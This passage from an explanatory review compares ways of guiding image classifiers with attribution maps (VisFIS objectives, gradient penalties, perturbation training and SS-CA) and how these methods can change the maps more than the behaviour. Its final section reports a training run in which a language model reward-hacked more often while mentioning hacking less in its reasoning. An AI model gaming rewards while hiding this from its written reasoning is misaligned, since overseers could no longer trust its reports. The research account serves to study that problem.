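- background: a kind of photograph that goes with a kind of clothing
- colour: a tint over the whole image

The shortcut matches the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. At 95%, a network that used only the shortcut would get 95% of similar test images right, but only 10% of images with a random shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the four VisFIS objectives separately and then together. Two of the objectives alter the training images. Sufficiency shows only the clothing on a uniform background, and uncertainty covers the clothing with a disc that also hides its outline. The other two, invariance and alignment, act on the input gradient.

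For each objective they tried five values of λ between 0.05 and 1, with five runs each, and reported medians.

### Accuracy, reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

The main measure of behaviour is accuracy on test images with a random shortcut. A measure of reliance then compares two kinds of artificial image, one showing only the clothing and the other only the shortcut:

foreground preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

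If a network classifies 60% of images correctly from the clothing alone and 90% from the patch alone, its foreground preference is −30 points. The shortcut always matches the class in these images, so a network that relies only on it can score 100%.

Plausibility is the share of attribution that falls on the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it with six attribution methods. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use derivatives, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

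To measure faithfulness, they replaced pixels step by step, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest-scoring ones. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of the highest-first order, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-first order. With n steps in total,

faithfulness = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. Suppose the answer changes as soon as the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels is removed, but stays the same when the lowest-scoring three quarters are removed. The score is then 1.55, the highest possible. A map that reversed this ranking would score −1.55.

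### Better maps with little gain in accuracy

The unguided networks did learn the shortcuts. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on images with the same correlation and fell on images with a random shortcut.

Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and improved the maps less. Its clearest gains were on patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the clothing removes both. A tint stays on the clothing when the background is removed, and neither kind of objective produced a large or consistent gain against it.

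Uncertainty rarely helped. Combining all four objectives did not combine their gains, and it often lowered accuracy considerably on images where the shortcut still worked. When the training images had no shortcut, no objective made much difference.

The reported accuracy gains are probably too high. According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ with the best accuracy on the same random-shortcut test images they used to report accuracy, though an appendix says they tuned λ on the validation set. Picking the best of five results inflates the apparent gain from every objective, even a useless one. If chance alone gave each median a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five useless settings would appear to gain about 0.6 points. An error of that size would matter much more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

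Sufficiency also produced the most reliable shift in foreground preference, but this measure is biased towards it because the test images with only the clothing look just like the images used in sufficiency training. Accuracy with a random shortcut doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

Maps based on derivatives improved clearly, while those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved by smaller amounts and less consistently. Training had acted on the input gradient, and the change carried over mainly to closely related methods.

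Faithfulness followed no clear pattern. In the convolutional network trained with a 95% background shortcut, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. With a 95% patch shortcut, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance shifted the map towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The unguided network's map could be very faithful because it highlighted the patch the network relied on.

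The measure itself may explain part of the drop. A network that relies on a small patch changes its answer as soon as that patch is removed. One that recognises a coat by its whole shape may keep its answer without the pixels the map ranks highest, which lowers the score even if the map is accurate.

Dembinsky and colleagues note that their synthetic images simplify real confounding, that they guided only the input gradient, and that they didn't tune the combined objective's four weights together. The losses on the map may also have been too weak to change behaviour much, since λ never exceeded 1 and the invariance loss was sometimes a hundredth of the prediction loss. The study has no random-guide control. They suggest, among other things, training on deliberately implausible guides, which would show how much a map can change without the behaviour changing.

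### How the gradient can vanish while the dependence grows

A small example shows how a network can satisfy a penalty on its input gradient without giving up the shortcut. Let the shortcut x always be 1 or −1 and always equal the label, and let the output be f = tanh(kx), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1. Its gradient is

∂f/∂x = k × (1 − tanh²(kx))

| k | Output at x = 1 | Gradient at x = ±1 | Change in output from x = −1 to x = 1 |
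|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 2.00 |

The output depends entirely on x in every row. Raising k from 1 to 5 nearly eliminates the gradient at the training points, because the steep part of the curve lies between them. It also brings the output closer to the labels, so the prediction loss and the penalty both push k up. The gradient at x = ±1 is largest when k is about 0.77, so the penalty pushes k towards zero only below that value.

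Now add a weak contribution from the clothing, c, which is also 1 or −1:

f = tanh(kx) + 0.1c

At k = 1, the clothing gets 19% of the input gradient's total attribution. At k = 5 it gets 99%, so the map looks almost perfect, but reversing the shortcut changes the output by 2.0 while reversing the clothing changes it by only 0.2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the clothing about 9%.

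This could explain why the maps made by hiding parts of the image improved less than the gradient maps, but Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test whether their networks had flattened out in this way.

The penalty's effect depends largely on which output it acts on. Ross and colleagues use the sum of the log probabilities. If tanh(kx) is the difference between the probabilities of two classes, the gradient of that sum at x = 1 is −2k × tanh(k), which is about −1.5 for k = 1 and −10 for k = 5. Their penalty therefore discourages the larger k. It doesn't help when the flattening happens in an earlier hidden unit that computes tanh(5x).

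### Training on perturbed inputs

Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty protects against large changes only if the network's output varies smoothly. They support this with an analysis of Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves to data. In their two-dimensional example, the curved decision boundary straightened only after they added a strong penalty on the network's weights.

In the tanh example, such a penalty would keep k small. But it also restricts how the network can respond to useful features. On the sugar beet leaves, the network with the gradient penalty used only a small region of each leaf, which Heo and colleagues attributed to excessive smoothing.

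Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and keep the label. For an example with x = 1 and label 1, suppose training also includes x = −1 with the same label. With t = tanh(k) and a weight α on the altered example, the loss is

(1 − t)² + α(1 + t)²

which is lowest at t = (1 − α)/(1 + α). With α = 1, that means t = 0 and k = 0, so the network ignores the shortcut completely.

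The change in x has to be large enough to cross the steep part of the curve. If training only moves x from 1 to 0.5, a network with k = 5 still outputs 0.987, so the training does little to change it.

Besides searching for the worst change to the marked pixels, Heo and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which computes limits on each unit's value instead. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its value must lie between −1 and 2. Carrying these ranges through every layer gives a guaranteed range for each class score. Training then uses the lowest score in the range for the correct class and the highest for the others. The method scales poorly to large networks, so they recommend it only for small ones.

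On digits with a decoy filling half the image, the size of the decoy's gradient was a poor guide to behaviour. Its median was 0.0023 after training with the gradient penalty and 6.7 after training with interval bounds, nearly 3,000 times larger, but worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 46.2% and 47.6%. The gradient penalty had apparently weakened the network's response to the digit as well. The decoy's gradient relative to the digit's was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the bounds. Using both methods together raised worst-group accuracy to 95.0%.

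Random noise is a much weaker perturbation when the shortcut occupies many inputs. Heo and colleagues consider D decoy inputs that all equal the label, and one real feature with noise of variance 1/K. If training adds noise of variance 1 to each decoy, the best linear model still gives the decoys a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 4, that weight is 0.2 for one decoy and 0.96 for a hundred.

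The table gives accuracy for each group of skin images, in which the shortcut is a coloured patch beside benign lesions. It also gives results on six classes from Salient-ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks marking relevant and irrelevant regions. The sensitivity score for these classes is higher when noise in the relevant regions affects the network more than noise in the irrelevant ones.

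| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancers | Salient-ImageNet: accuracy | Salient-ImageNet: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Attack on marked pixels | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.0 |

On Salient-ImageNet, the attack reduced reliance on irrelevant regions more than the gradient penalty did, and lowered accuracy less. The skin results are less encouraging because every guided network recognised more of the benign lesions without a patch but missed more cancers. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy on cancers by 16 points. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to classify lesions as benign.

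We might also expect a network that ignores the patch to do about equally well on benign lesions with and without one. The gap was 41 points after ordinary training and still 29 points with both methods. Heo and colleagues think the images with patches may be easier, because they consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that the networks still used the patch.

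### Counterfactual images built from attributions

Attributions can also determine how to alter the training images. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the problem that a network may recognise a swan only by its head, and so fail when the head is hidden, even if the neck and wings are visible. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA), uses no guide map. It finds the regions a network depends on, weakens them in the image, and trains the network to give the same answer from what is left.

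For a photograph of a goose, the steps are:

1. Pick a rival class at random from the network's highest-scoring wrong answers, such as "coot".
2. Divide the image into regions and build up a set S by adding one region at a time, choosing whichever raises the score below the most.
3. Weaken the chosen regions. Keep the result only if the lead of "goose" over its strongest rival shrinks but the network still answers "goose".
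4. Fill the regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured versions of the image, and train on the result with the label "goose".

With g and r for the probabilities of "goose" and the rival, the score in step 2 is

F(S) = a × [ r(without S) + 1 − r(S alone) ] + b × [ 1 − g(without S) + g(S alone) ]

A region scores well if hiding it changes the model's prediction from goose to coot and showing only that region changes it back to goose. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the best setting made *a* four times as large as *b*.

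The table shows what each part of the method added for CLIP, trained on ImageNet and tested on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-S).

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| Regions chosen by Grad-CAM | 71.6% | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Regions chosen by the counterfactual search | 72.4% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| Counterfactual search and mixed filling | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |

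With CLIP, the full method gained 18 points on ImageNet-R, about 3 from the search and the other 15 from the mixed filling. The comparison didn't test the same filling on random regions, so we can't tell how much of the 15-point gain depends on attributions. CLIP is also an unusual case because Chen and colleagues kept its image encoder frozen and trained only a classifier. With ResNet-101, which they fine-tuned in full, SS-CA raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.6 points and left accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged.

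SS-CA makes a network use more of the available evidence, whether or not that evidence is causal. Suppose a network recognises waterbirds by their beaks, and the search hides a beak. The altered image passes step 3 if the water behind the bird is enough for the network to give the same answer. Training on that image rewards the network for using the water. Sufficiency avoids this by removing the water, which it can do only because someone has supplied a mask.

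### A parallel in language models

Training on the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers can also change the visible account more than the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate the effect of such training. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking (using a shortcut to get a high score) became 61% less frequent over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the text caused the drop.
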